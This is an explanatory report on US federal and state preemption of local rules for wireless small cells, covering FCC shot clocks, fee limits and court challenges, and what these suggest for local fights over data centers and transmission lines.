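# What small cell preemption suggests about overriding local objections to data centers and power lines

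## Who decides where antennas, data centers and power lines go

Small cell preemption is American law that limits what cities and counties may demand of companies installing small cells, which are low-power antennas, usually on street poles, that each cover a few city blocks and help carry 5G service. Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws or decisions of a lower one. Congress began preempting local rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, telephone and cable, went much further in 2018, and many state legislatures passed similar laws. Cities objected that they were losing control of their own streets. Carriers answered that they could not wait on thousands of separate councils if they were to build a national network.

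Data centers and high-voltage power lines now raise the same dispute as wireless antennas, at a far larger scale. Many towns want to refuse them, and some lawyers and politicians want to override those refusals. Overriding here means using preemption to let a project go ahead after a local government has refused or delayed it. Whether the wireless rules are a useful guide depends first on who has power over land.

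### Local control of land

States have the power to decide where antennas, data centers and power lines go, but most have delegated it to local governments. State legislatures did this when zoning took hold in the mid-1920s, and the property-law scholar Ashira Pelman Ostrow notes in *Preempting Zoning* (2020) that they have refused to reclaim the power since. When a state does step in, it usually adds its own review to the local one. This can backfire, because every extra study or hearing gives a hostile locality another chance to stall.

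A zoning ordinance divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Some uses are allowed "by right", which means staff issue the permit if the plans meet written standards. Others need a conditional use permit, also called a special use permit, which a board can refuse or grant with conditions on things like noise or landscaping after a public hearing. For any other use, the owner has to persuade the council to change the zoning map or the ordinance's text. Planning staff in Henderson County, North Carolina (2024) described a typical arrangement for cell towers. Companies could build towers under 200 feet by right in every district, but taller ones needed a special use permit and could go only in the industrial zone.

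The rules can also change while a project is under way. In 2025 the city of Trenton, Ohio, amended its zoning to allow data centers in an industrial district, and the developer Prologis began work on one there. In November 2026 about 80 percent of Trenton's voters approved a charter amendment that bans any data center drawing more than 25 megawatts, according to Giella (2026), *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. Prologis, whose project would draw 250 megawatts, sued on November 12, arguing that it has "vested" rights, meaning that Ohio law protects an owner who has obtained valid permits and spent heavily in reliance on them.

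A moratorium is blunter and quicker. The local government stops accepting or approving applications for a time, usually while it writes new rules. According to WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), Frederick County, Maryland, imposed a six-month moratorium on new data centers in the summer of 2025 and followed it with a zoning map that restricts where they can go. Baltimore County later froze data center development until it completes a study, or until 2027 at the latest. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Most of these were pauses rather than bans, though the difference may be small for a developer with a lender and a delivery date.

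The usual argument for leaving such decisions to local people is that they know the place. The Supreme Court made this argument in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.*, the 1926 case that upheld zoning, when it held that whether a building belongs somewhere depends on "the circumstances and the locality". The Court added that judges should let a local judgment stand if it was "fairly debatable". The moral argument is that those who live beside a waste plant should have the largest say about it. Ostrow accepts both arguments but still thinks local control goes wrong in the aggregate. Each town that excludes an unwanted facility may be acting sensibly for its own residents, but if every town does so, the region ends up without the facility. Even where towns have no formal veto, local opposition often has the same effect.

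### What preemption can and cannot do

Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law and binds state judges to apply it. Linebaugh and Holmes, in the Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025), follow the Supreme Court in naming three kinds. In express preemption, a statute specifies which state or local laws it displaces. The other two are called implied preemption because courts infer them from what Congress has done. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left states no room. Courts may also find field preemption where the federal interest clearly dominates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal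 Preemption* (2019).

A valid federal regulation preempts state law just as a statute does, provided that the agency stays within the authority Congress gave it. Where Congress has specified how far preemption goes, as it has for wireless equipment, the agency may not go further.

Courts require unmistakably clear wording from Congress before they let federal law come between a state and its own cities. Some states had barred their cities from selling telecommunications service, and the FCC declined when cities asked it to strike down the bans. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court agreed with the agency because the federal law was not clear enough. Congress may void a town's ban on antennas, but even with clear wording it may not order the council to pass an ordinance or make planning staff carry out a federal program. The Constitution gives Congress power over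 people and companies and leaves the states to govern themselves.

A state legislature faces fewer obstacles. Cities get their zoning power from the state, so an ordinary statute can usually take it back, although some state constitutions protect home rule, the authority of cities to govern local matters. States recently pressed towns to allow more homes by requiring set procedures and objective standards, without abolishing local zoning. De Boer (2026), in *State Intervention in Local Zoning*, proposes the same "light preemption" for data centers.

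Ostrow calls the federal version of this approach "process preemption." The local board still decides each application, but federal law constrains how it decides, and a court can step in if the board breaks the rules. The alternative is to give the decision to somebody else. Much of the argument about data centers and power lines is about which of the two a government would need.

### Antennas, server halls and wires

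A mobile phone network is made up of cells, each served by its own radio equipment. Macro towers, the older kind of site, are tall and powerful and cover a wide area. A small cell reaches only hundreds of feet, so a carrier needs many of them close together. According to the court staff's summary of the Ninth Circuit's *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the main challenge to the FCC's 2018 rules, 5G requires thousands of them. Under the FCC's definition, an antenna may take up no more than 3 cubic feet and the other equipment no more than 28, roughly the capacity of a large refrigerator. The pole is generally no taller than about 50 feet. It often stands in the right-of-way, the public strip along a street where poles, pipes and cables go, and the city may own the pole too, so the city is often the carrier's landlord as well as its regulator.

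A data center is a building that houses servers, chips, and storage and networking equipment, along with cooling systems and usually generators in case the grid fails. The largest, which the industry calls hyperscale, often exceed a million square feet, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to stop or restrict them. The Trenton project is close to that size. At full load, its 250 megawatts would match the average consumption of about 200,000 American homes. Such a campus normally sits on private land, so the city's power over it comes from zoning, not from owning the street.

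A transmission line carries electricity in bulk at high voltage, often 230,000 volts or more, between power plants and the substations that feed towns and large users. Its steel towers or poles are commonly at least 100 feet tall and stand in a cleared strip that can be 150 feet wide or more. The route may run for tens or hundreds of miles. The builder needs rights over every parcel along the route and, in most states, approval from a state agency.

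These differences affect how much a refusal sets a project back. If a city turns down one small cell, the carrier can often try the next pole. A developer who loses a data center site can look in another county, but has to start again on land, permits and grid connection (the process and works that join a large user to the electricity network). A transmission line has no use until it is complete, so one refusal in the middle can leave the sections on either side unusable.

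### The two provisions of 1996

Congress gave "rapid deployment of new telecommunications technologies" as one aim of the *Telecommunications Act of 1996*. Two of its provisions matter most in disputes about antennas. Lawyers cite both by their section numbers in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes.

The first, section 253, appears in the U.S. Code as *Removal of barriers to entry*. It opens by banning any state or city rule that would "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from offering telecommunications service. The words about effect matter most, since few cities forbid phone service outright, but a fee, a delay or a design rule might have the same effect. "Effective prohibition" has become shorthand for the question of when it does.

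Two exceptions follow, which lawyers call safe harbors. Subsection (b) lets a state protect public safety, consumers, service quality and universal service (affordable service everywhere), as long as its requirements treat competitors neutrally. Subsection (c) lets states and local governments manage their rights-of-way and charge telecommunications companies "fair and reasonable compensation" for using them, if the charge is public and does not favor any company. So a city can make a carrier repair the sidewalk it digs up and pay for the space it occupies, but it can't charge a newcomer several times what it charges the established phone company for the same use.

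Subsection (d) directs the FCC to preempt any requirement that violates (a) or (b), after giving notice and taking public comment. Because Congress left (c) off that list, cities can argue that disputes over street management and rent belong in court, not before the agency.

The second provision, section 332(c)(7) of the U.S. Code (*Mobile services*), instead starts by preserving local authority. Under the heading "Preservation of local zoning authority", subsection (A) leaves decisions about placing, building and modifying wireless facilities with state and local governments, apart from the limits in subsection (B). Some of those limits concern the outcome. A local government may not unreasonably discriminate among providers of equivalent services, and it may not prohibit wireless service or regulate in a way that has that effect.

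Others concern procedure. The local government must act on an application within a reasonable time, given the nature of the request. If it refuses, it must do so in writing and support the refusal with substantial evidence in a written record.

The limit that has angered residents most concerns health. If an antenna complies with the FCC's rules on radio emissions, no state or local government may regulate its location because of the environmental effects of those emissions. The rationale is that a federal agency sets one exposure standard for the country, so thousands of zoning boards should not each reassess the science. Residents can still tell the board that they fear radiation, but the board cannot base its decision on that fear. To reject the antenna, it needs another ground, such as appearance or height, and evidence to support it.

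Under section 332(c)(7), an applicant has 30 days to sue after a final refusal or a failure to act, and the court must hear the case quickly. Only complaints about emissions can go to the FCC instead. Congress did not define the hardest terms, including "reasonable period of time" and "the effect of prohibiting", and the FCC's 2018 orders were largely an attempt to define them.

On its face, neither provision covers data centers, since one protects the ability to provide telecommunications service and the other protects the placement of facilities for wireless service. Even so, in an alert republished by Mondaq, WilmerHale attorneys list express and implied preemption under the Telecommunications Act among the claims they expect against state data center laws.

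### Why the comparison is being made now

Public opinion turned against data centers quickly. Christian Britschgi wrote in Reason on September 1, 2026, that a year earlier most people had shown no interest in them, and those with a view had split evenly. By the time he wrote, survey after survey found large majorities against building them nearby. On November 3, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, approving 27 that limited or opposed data centers and rejecting 13 that would have helped them, according to the Ballotpedia count that Giella cites.

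Britschgi does not expect states to protect data centers from local restrictions as they did housing, because governors are joining the crackdown. He looks to Washington, where President Trump had just declared "Let Data Reign", and cites the 1996 Act as a precedent for a federal override of local zoning. Experts who spoke to Bloomberg Law in June pointed to gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents instead, according to a summary of the story by the law firm Bracewell (2026). Bracewell's Scott Segal told the reporter that the country would build data centers anyway because "It's too important".

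The AI Now Institute, in *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, asks Congress to keep data center permits under state and local control and to make clear that a president cannot use emergency powers to override zoning.

The precedents differ, though, in how far they override local control. A federal commission approves the route of an interstate gas pipeline, and its approval lets the company take land from unwilling owners. States decide on most power lines, and the federal government can step in only in limited cases, under a law Congress has had to fix. The wireless law is the mildest, since it leaves the decision with the city and sets rules for how the city makes it. In 2020 Ostrow proposed extending that model to wind farms, arguing that deadlines and written reasons would make the public more likely to accept contested approvals. Her argument assumes that local governments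 will often approve projects if they have to give reasons for their decisions. The FCC came to doubt that assumption for small cells, and by 2018 it was writing much stricter rules.

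## What the federal rules stop cities from doing

Between 2009 and 2018 the FCC turned the broad wording of the 1996 Act into deadlines, fee levels and design standards. In 2012 Congress added a stricter statute for work on existing sites. Cities can still refuse most new antennas, but they must do so on time, in writing and for a reason federal law allows. The FCC's *Build America* (2025), a notice proposing further wireless rules, also summarizes the ones already in force.

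### The 2009 deadlines

The 1996 Act requires cities to decide wireless applications within a "reasonable period of time." In 2009 the FCC set that period at 90 days for collocations, which add antennas to existing structures, and 150 days for other applications, chiefly for new towers. Lawyers call these deadlines shot clocks.

The clock starts when the company files, even if the city considers the application incomplete. If something is missing, the city can stop the clock by telling the company in writing, within 30 days, exactly what it needs. The clock resumes when the company responds, and the city then has 10 days to object that items from its first list are still missing.

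If the deadline passes without a decision, the FCC treats the silence as a "failure to act", and the applicant can sue. To win, the city has to show that this application reasonably needed more time, whereas before 2009 the company had to persuade a judge that its wait was unreasonable.

The shot clocks limit how long a city can take to decide, but they don't stop it from refusing. A city that refuses an application on the last day has met its deadline, and the company then has to challenge the city's reasons. On the final day of an extended review period, Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected an application from the network builder ExteNet as incomplete. According to the FCC, a federal court found in 2020 that this did not break the shot clock rules on incomplete applications.

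### Section 6409: changes to existing sites

Under Section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012, a state or local government "may not deny, and shall approve" certain changes to an existing tower or base station (antennas and equipment on a building, pole or other structure). The change must add, remove or replace transmission equipment and must not "substantially change the physical dimensions" of the site. A carrier that swaps 4G antennas for 5G ones on its own tower would normally apply under this section.

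Most disputes are about the word "substantially", which the FCC defined in 2014. A tower outside the right-of-way can grow by 10 percent, or by enough to fit one more row of antennas up to 20 feet from the nearest existing row, whichever is greater. For example, if a 150-foot tower has antennas at the top, the city must let the owner add a row of 8-foot antennas that makes it 28 feet taller. Poles along the street can grow by 10 percent or 10 feet, whichever is greater, so a 30-foot pole that already lawfully carries an antenna can grow to 40 feet.

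A city may also refuse a change as substantial if the company would have to dig outside the existing site, or if the change would defeat the site's concealment or break a condition of the original permit. But the city cannot use such a condition to block growth that the size limits allow. In an FCC example, a permit required a three-foot cover over a three-foot antenna. The city has to accept a four-foot antenna, though it can insist on a bigger cover if the company can reasonably install one.

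The city has 60 days to approve a qualifying request. It may ask for documents that show whether the request qualifies, but not for proof that the carrier needs the equipment. If the city misses the deadline, the request is "deemed granted". The permit takes effect once the applicant notifies the city in writing that the time has run out. A city that thinks the change was too large to qualify then has to go to court.

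Cities have fought hardest over what counts as concealment. In 2020 the FCC ruled that it covers only features meant to make a site look like something else, such as a tree or a flagpole. A federal appeals court sent that ruling back in 2024 because the agency had skipped the required public comment. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that supports tighter limits on cities, argues that local governments can now refuse upgrades by calling almost any aesthetic condition concealment. It cites Albemarle County, Virginia, where officials must deny an application unless the design minimizes visibility.

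Neighbors also have reason to object. Suppose a council approved a tower only because trees hid it. Under the FCC's reading, the owner may extend the tower above the tree line, because nobody can replace a grove of mature trees with a taller one. The council might never have approved the taller tower.

### The Moratoria Order of August 2018

In August 2018 the FCC declared that moratoria on building telecommunications facilities violate section 253's ban on effective prohibition. The order covers fiber and telephone lines as well as antennas and distinguishes two kinds of moratorium.

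An express moratorium is a written rule that stops or suspends the acceptance, processing or approval of applications. A de facto moratorium has the same result without a formal ban. A city imposes one, for example, when it refuses to process applications, will not issue permits for a whole category of structures, or often takes months or years to act on applications. A delay counts only if it is so unreasonable or indefinite that it discourages companies from applying or keeps them from building.

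A city cannot justify an express moratorium by keeping it short or by using the time to write new rules. The FCC allows exceptions only in narrow cases, such as a natural disaster. Frederick County's six-month pause on data centers would therefore have been presumptively unlawful if it had applied to antennas. This is one of the biggest differences between the two industries, because local governments have used pauses more than any other tool against data centers.

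The order bans moratoria but carries no fine and grants no permit. A company can ask the FCC to preempt the local rule under section 253(d), or it can sue, although federal appeals courts disagree about what lawsuits section 253 allows. It is harder to challenge a city that does nothing, because the section covers local statutes, regulations and "legal requirements", and one federal judge could not see how mere inaction violated it. Moratoria continued after the order. Keene, New Hampshire; Hawaii County; and Easton, Connecticut, adopted temporary bans on 5G in 2020, and five years later the FCC was still asking whether those bans remained in effect and whether it should preempt them.

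### The Small Cell Order of September 2018

A month later the FCC issued its most far-reaching order, which deals with small cells and reads "effective prohibition" broadly. Several federal courts had used a significant gap test, under which a city could not refuse a site if it was the least intrusive way to close a significant gap in the carrier's coverage. A carrier that already covered a neighborhood therefore had little basis for challenging a refusal there. The FCC instead adopted a material inhibition test, under which a local rule is unlawful if it materially limits a company's ability to compete, including its ability to add network capacity, introduce new services or improve existing ones.

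The city code of Ithaca, New York, defines a significant gap as a place where customers cannot connect or hold a call, and it excludes a carrier's wish for "future capacity". Under the FCC's interpretation, a rule that blocks that extra capacity is an effective prohibition. The difference matters a great deal for 5G because carriers install most small cells to relieve congestion in places that already have a signal.

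#### Deadlines for small cells

The order gives a city 60 days to decide on a small cell that would go on an existing structure and 90 days if the company needs a new one. These deadlines apply to every permit the city requires, including building and electrical permits. Cities had argued that the 2009 deadlines covered only zoning. A carrier can file for many small cells at once, and the city gets no extra time for the batch. If the city tells the applicant within 10 days that an initial application is incomplete, the 60 or 90 days start over once the applicant supplies what is missing.

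A missed small cell deadline does not grant the permit. If the city still does not issue it, the applicant must sue, but the FCC's order strengthens its case by treating the delay as a failure to act and presuming that the city has effectively prohibited service. The agency expected that most cities would issue the permits after missing the deadline, and that a company that had to sue would have "a straightforward case" for a court order.

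Judges still decide the remedy, however. In 2022 a federal court ordered the town of Colonie, New York, to approve AT&T's small cell immediately. A year later a court in California agreed with Verizon that Berkeley had failed to act in time, but postponed the remedy until it had resolved another claim.

The FCC considered a "deemed granted" rule for small cells in 2018. It wrote that "there may be merit" in the idea but did not adopt it because it expected the new permit deadlines to be enough. It said it might return to the question if they were not.

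| Application | Days to decide | If the city misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying change to an existing site (section 6409) | 60 | Permit takes effect when the applicant notifies the city |
| Small cell on an existing structure | 60 | Applicant may sue; presumed failure to act and effective prohibition |
| Small cell on a new structure | 90 | Same |
| Larger antenna on an existing structure | 90 | Applicant may sue; presumed failure to act |
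| New tower or other larger facility | 150 | Same |

#### Fees

The Small Cell Order limits what cities can charge carriers for processing applications, using the street and attaching equipment to city-owned poles. A fee must approximate the city's costs, those costs must be reasonable, and the city may not charge one company more than a similar competitor. If a city hires an expensive consultant to review applications, it cannot automatically pass on the bill. A fee set as a percentage of a carrier's revenue will usually violate the order because it isn't based on the city's costs.

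The FCC also published fee levels that it presumes to be lawful. A city can charge $500 for an application that covers up to five small cells, plus $100 for each additional one, or $1,000 if the company wants to put up a new pole. It can also charge $270 a year for each small cell, which has to cover both the use of the street and the rent of the pole. A city can charge more if it can show that its costs are higher. FCC staff confirmed in 2021, in a dispute between Verizon and Clark County, Nevada, that a local government has to justify a fee once a company shows that the fee exceeds the published level.

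At $270 each, a city with 200 small cells on its poles would earn $54,000 a year. Application fees would add a one-time $20,000 if every antenna went on an existing pole. AT&T reported that Portland, Oregon, charged between $3,500 and $7,500 per small cell. At those rates, the same 200 small cells would bring in between $700,000 and $1.5 million a year, roughly 13 to 28 times the $54,000.

Some of the difference could be a real cost. If this city spent $100,000 a year inspecting poles, keeping records and coordinating street work for the 200 sites, it could charge $500 a year for each, provided it was ready to prove the figure. It cannot charge what the location is worth to the carrier, as a rooftop owner would.

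The FCC justified going this far by arguing that carriers have limited budgets. If one large city charges high rents, a carrier may still build there, because it needs the customers, and cut back in a smaller town instead. The agency therefore considered how fees affect deployment nationwide and concluded, partly from an economic study, that above-cost fees prohibit service in the aggregate even where no single fee would. This stretches the word "prohibit" considerably, since it means a city can break the law by charging a fee that its carriers are willing and able to pay.

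#### Appearance

Cities can regulate how small cells look, but the FCC's order allowed only requirements that were reasonable, no more burdensome than those the city applied to other infrastructure, objective, and published in advance. A requirement counted as reasonable if companies could technically comply with it and it aimed to prevent unsightly or out-of-character installations.

A city could therefore require antennas in a matching color, or a cover of a certain size, if it published the standard before the carrier applied. It could not reject a design because the council disliked it at the meeting. It also could not require carriers to bury all wireless equipment, since antennas do not work underground. The second part of the test was the most intrusive. A city that let the electric company hang bare transformers on its poles would have struggled to justify hiding every antenna. A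 court struck down that part in 2020, along with the requirement that standards be "objective", so cities now have more freedom over design than the FCC intended.

If a design rule fails the test, federal law preempts it. As with fees, the company usually has to bring the case.

### The wireless proposals of September 2025

The FCC took up the subject again on September 30, 2025. In its press release, it promised to ["supercharge"](https://docs.fcc.gov) construction, but the notice contains draft rule text only on section 6409. That text would write the agency's 2020 views on concealment and permit conditions into its regulations, this time with the public comment that the court had required. In nearly all the rest of the notice, the FCC asks questions, and it would have to choose and defend its answers before they could bind any city.

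The largest question is whether to extend the 2018 limits from small cells to macro towers. Towers already have deadlines, so the main change would be to fees. The FCC tentatively concluded that its reasoning about carriers' limited budgets applies "with equal force" to towers. It listed local fees that it might preempt, including a base application fee of $25,776 in Thurston County, Washington, and annual charges in Phoenix that run from about $4,000 to more than $27,000 for large sites in the right-of-way. The agency doubted that such fees reflect costs, partly because some are flat rates that ignore the details of each site. A flat rate is weak evidence of this by itself, since the FCC's own $500 figure is also a flat rate.

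The FCC also reopened the question of remedies. It asked whether to treat a wireless permit as granted when a city misses the deadline, which would give small cells and towers the remedy that section 6409 provides. It asked, too, whether to create a "rocket docket", a faster procedure for ruling on section 253(d) disputes, so that a company could go to the agency instead of through a slow lawsuit. Cities could object, as before, that section 253(d) leaves disputes over street management and rent to the courts.

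Some of the FCC's other questions show how broadly effective prohibition could be interpreted. The agency asked whether a rule that keeps antennas several hundred feet from homes might be a disguised attempt to regulate radio emissions, which federal law forbids. San Mateo, California, had considered a 300-foot distance. The FCC also asked whether a city that makes carriers reapply every ten years might be prohibiting service by adding new conditions each time, and whether state and local laws on artificial intelligence might qualify because carriers use AI to run their networks.

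Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026) reports that cities, counties and their state associations made up most of the opposition. The comment period closed in January 2026. In August the FCC's regulatory agenda listed November 2 as the projected effective date for final rules. Broadband Breakfast described those rules as covering local review of "certain wireless infrastructure modifications". That description sounds more like the section 6409 text than the wider set of questions.

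The FCC appears to have missed that date, as no final rules had been reported by early December. On September 30 it did cut back its own environmental reviews of wireless construction (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*), but that change does not affect city permits. Agenda dates are only targets, so the delay does not mean that the FCC has dropped the plan.

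### The wireline proposals of June 2026

On June 25, 2026, the FCC proposed similar limits for wireline networks, meaning fiber and other cables that companies bury under streets or string along poles. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) would presume that a city has effectively prohibited service if it has not acted within 120 days on every authorization a company needs for a stretch of right-of-way. The 120 days would start with the first application, or with the first step the city requires before applying. A city could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a project was unusually complex.

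The case for a deadline rests largely on companies' accounts. Crown Castle, which builds fiber and small cell networks, reported that Los Angeles takes nine months on average to issue a permit for underground fiber. T-Mobile described an Ohio city where 70 people in 13 departments review a single application. But Leawood, Kansas, handles complete applications in one or two business days, and the FCC acknowledged that many governments already finish well within 120 days.

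Local governments replied that applicants cause much of the trouble. Cities in Minnesota said that one company that had complained of delay took months to complete its own application. Arlington, Texas, reported that it approved all but one of the roughly 65 tower applications it received each year, and that companies used only 20 of the sites. It estimated that staff time spent on unused tower and cable permits cost about $35,000 in total.

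Cities also argue that the ban on effective prohibition does not imply a deadline, because if it did, Congress would not have needed to write one for wireless. Section 332 requires cities to act on wireless applications within a reasonable time, but section 253, the only one of the two that covers cables, has no such requirement. The FCC answered that it was identifying the point at which delay stops companies from building, not defining a reasonable time, so it chose a number near the top of the 30-to-150-day range that commenters had suggested.

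The proposal would limit fees more strictly than the 2018 order in one respect. Cities could recover only "actual and direct" costs, meaning costs they could document and would not have incurred without that company's project. The FCC asked whether cities should also be allowed to recover a share of general street upkeep. It proposed fee levels that would be presumed lawful but did not specify the amounts, because nobody had supplied the data. Anything a city demanded in kind, such as free use of a cable, would count toward those levels.

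Dallas warned that losing the revenue could push up property taxes. Other local governments argued that "fair and reasonable compensation" should mean the market rent a private landowner would get. The FCC replied that there is no market for city streets, because a company that needs to cross a city has nobody else to rent from.

The FCC did not propose to treat wireline permit applications as granted when a city fails to act on time, and it doubted that it had the power to do so. Section 253(d) lets the agency preempt a local requirement but does not expressly let it order a city to issue a permit. A company waiting on a slow city could therefore win a ruling that the city's procedures were invalid and still lack permission to dig.

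## How the federal rules fared in court

Cities began challenging the FCC's wireless rules soon after the agency set its first deadlines in 2009, and for more than a decade they mostly lost. *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that made judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, helped the FCC win. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. Courts now disagree about when a city's refusal amounts to an effective prohibition, the most important question under the 1996 Act.

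### City of Arlington v. FCC

The doctrine took its name from a 1984 case about air pollution rules. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question in the statute. If not, the judge had to accept any reasonable answer from the agency, even when the judge would have read the statute differently.

Two Texas cities, Arlington and San Antonio, argued that the FCC could not rely on Chevron deference to defend its 2009 deadlines. Section 332(c)(7) preserves local authority over wireless sites except for the limits it lists, and nearly all disputes under it go to court. The cities inferred that Congress wanted judges to interpret those limits. They said courts should not defer to an agency on whether it had power over the subject.

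In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by six votes to three. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that courts had no workable way to separate questions about the extent of an agency's power from other questions about what a statute means, since an agency that misreads its statute exceeds its power either way. Congress had put the FCC in charge of administering the whole Act, so courts had to defer to its reasonable reading of section 332(c)(7). The justices did not review the 90-day and 150-day periods themselves. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already upheld them, and its ruling stood.

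Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. He thought judges could defer to an agency's interpretation of a provision only after deciding for themselves that Congress had given the agency the power to interpret it. Eleven years later he wrote the opinion that abolished the deference doctrine.

### City of Portland v. United States

After *Arlington*, cities that objected to the 2018 orders could no longer argue that the FCC lacked authority to interpret the Act. They had to show that its interpretation was unreasonable or that it had not justified its conclusions. Dozens of local governments sued, as did several carriers that wanted stricter rules and power companies that objected to a related order on utility poles. In August 2020 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld almost all of the rules.

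The cities' broadest argument was that the FCC had to prove an actual prohibition before it could preempt a local rule. They cited a 2008 decision in which the same court had required more than "the mere possibility" of one. The judges answered that the 2008 decision had also accepted the material inhibition test, which the FCC had used since a 1997 payphone dispute. In that dispute, the agency let a town ban outdoor payphones on private property because companies could still put them indoors or on public land. The test had become much harder on cities by 2018, but the judges accepted the FCC's explanation that a 5G network needs so many sites that burdens too small to matter for older equipment can add up to a serious obstacle.

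#### Fees and Judge Bress's dissent

Cities also argued that whether a fee exceeds a city's costs has nothing to do with whether it stops anyone from providing service. Two of the three judges replied that the FCC had relied on the combined effect of above-cost fees on carriers' budgets nationwide, and had not claimed such a link city by city.

The FCC's evidence included statements from carriers, one of which described a city that had completely halted deployment by trying to charge $20,000 for each small cell plus $6,000 a year. The agency also cited a study from Corning, which makes optical fiber, estimating that lower fees would free $2.4 billion for places that carriers had considered unprofitable. The majority thought this was enough, since a court reviewing an agency's factual findings requires only evidence that a reasonable person might accept. The majority added that examining the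 effect of fees in each of 89,000 state and local governments would be nearly impossible, and that cities had proposed no other workable standard. They also held that a right to "fair and reasonable compensation" does not include a right to a profit.

Judge Daniel Bress joined the rest of the opinion but would have thrown out the ban on above-cost fees. He wrote that a fee deters a carrier because of what the carrier has to pay, regardless of the city's own expenses. He imagined a small town that charges $500, one cent more than its costs, and a big city that charges $2,000 and spends all of it on the permit. Under the FCC's reasoning, only the small town would be breaking the law.

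Bress also thought the Corning study did not support the rule. It estimated what carriers would save if every city capped its fees near the median in recent state laws, but nobody had shown that those caps matched cities' costs. The study assumed a cap of $150 a year per site, while the FCC presumed that $270 was lawful. Every local rule costs carriers something, so if forgone savings were enough to prove a prohibition, the FCC could preempt almost any of them. Bress accepted that better evidence might justify the ban. The majority did not explain the mismatch between the two figures, and his is the objection future challengers are most likely to revive.

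#### Deadlines and moratoria

The panel unanimously upheld the 60-day and 90-day deadlines, noting that they create only presumptions, which a city can rebut. It also agreed that the deadlines could cover building and electrical permits, because the Act applies to requests to "construct" wireless facilities as well as to "place" them. Otherwise a city could approve the zoning and then delay the electrical permit.

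Carriers argued that the FCC should have adopted the "deemed granted" remedy for small cells too. The judges concluded that it did not have to, because the 1996 Act requires only that a city "act" within a reasonable time, whereas under the 2012 law on existing sites a city "shall approve" a qualifying request. They did not decide whether the FCC could adopt the remedy, which matters because the agency asked in 2025 whether it should.

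Only Portland challenged the order against moratoria. It feared that the order would outlaw ordinary seasonal limits on construction, such as rules against digging up streets during a freeze. The judges read the order more narrowly, noting that it allows ordinary delay. The FCC could still forbid short bans aimed at antennas, because some localities had repeatedly renewed "temporary" bans.

#### Appearance

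The judges struck down two of the FCC's limits on local design rules. Under the first, a city's design requirements for small cells could be no more burdensome than those for other infrastructure. Congress had barred only unreasonable discrimination among providers of equivalent services. The negotiators who wrote the final text had explained that a city that allows a tower in a commercial district need not allow a competitor's 50-foot tower in a residential one. The FCC's limit was stricter than Congress's standard, so the judges rejected it even though they were still deferring to the agency.

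The court also rejected the requirement that design standards be "objective". The FCC had concluded that subjective standards raise costs without any public benefit, a conclusion the court called "unexplained and unexplainable". An ordinance requiring antennas to suit the character of a neighborhood serves an ordinary zoning purpose, and the FCC's own aim of preventing "out-of-character" installations involves the same kind of judgment. The FCC's other limits on design rules survived.

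#### City property and the Constitution

Cities argued that they manage their poles as owners rather than regulators. Federal law generally does not preempt a city's choices when the city acts like a private business. The judges agreed with the FCC that cities act as regulators when they control access to their streets, because they manage the streets for the public rather than for profit. Without that conclusion, the fee limits would not have applied to rents on city poles.

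The cities then argued that the FCC had taken their property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. They compared the order to a New York law that forced landlords to accept cable television equipment, which the Supreme Court had ruled a taking. The appeals court answered that cities could still refuse access for several reasons and could recover their actual costs when they granted it. That answer would be weaker if the FCC ever treated applications to use city poles as granted by default.

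The cities also said the deadlines forced their officials to carry out a federal program, which the Tenth Amendment forbids. The judges disagreed because the orders give companies a right against certain local restrictions and do not require city staff to run a federal program. In *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), another appeals court had already rejected a similar claim against the stronger remedy for existing sites, reasoning that local officials do not have to do anything when a permit takes effect by default.

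The cities asked the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's fee ruling, and in June 2021 it declined. The refusal left the ruling in force but did not settle whether the FCC had read the law correctly.

### The end of Chevron deference

The Ninth Circuit had upheld the orders "given the deference owed to the agency", and that deference affected the most contested issues. On fees, the majority relied on a Supreme Court ruling that an agency "easily" meets the *Chevron* standard if its new approach is simpler to administer. On city-owned poles, the judges asked whether the FCC had reasonably concluded that cities act as regulators. They did not say that the FCC's reading of the law was the best one on either issue.

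In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over who pays for observers on fishing boats, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best. They can consider an agency's view, especially if it draws on long experience, but they may not adopt it just because the statute is ambiguous.

Two qualifications in Roberts's opinion help the FCC. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain binding precedent, so *City of Portland* still governs in the western states. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for instance by using a flexible word like "reasonable". That makes the FCC's deadlines fairly secure, since they specify how long a "reasonable period of time" is.

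The FCC's fee limits are more vulnerable in court. The right-of-way provision includes the words "fair and reasonable compensation", but the FCC chose not to treat it as a separate ban on high fees. It relied instead on the ban on rules that "have the effect of prohibiting" service, wording that does not give an agency the same kind of discretion. A court interpreting that wording for itself would have to decide whether a fee even one dollar above cost has the effect of prohibiting service.

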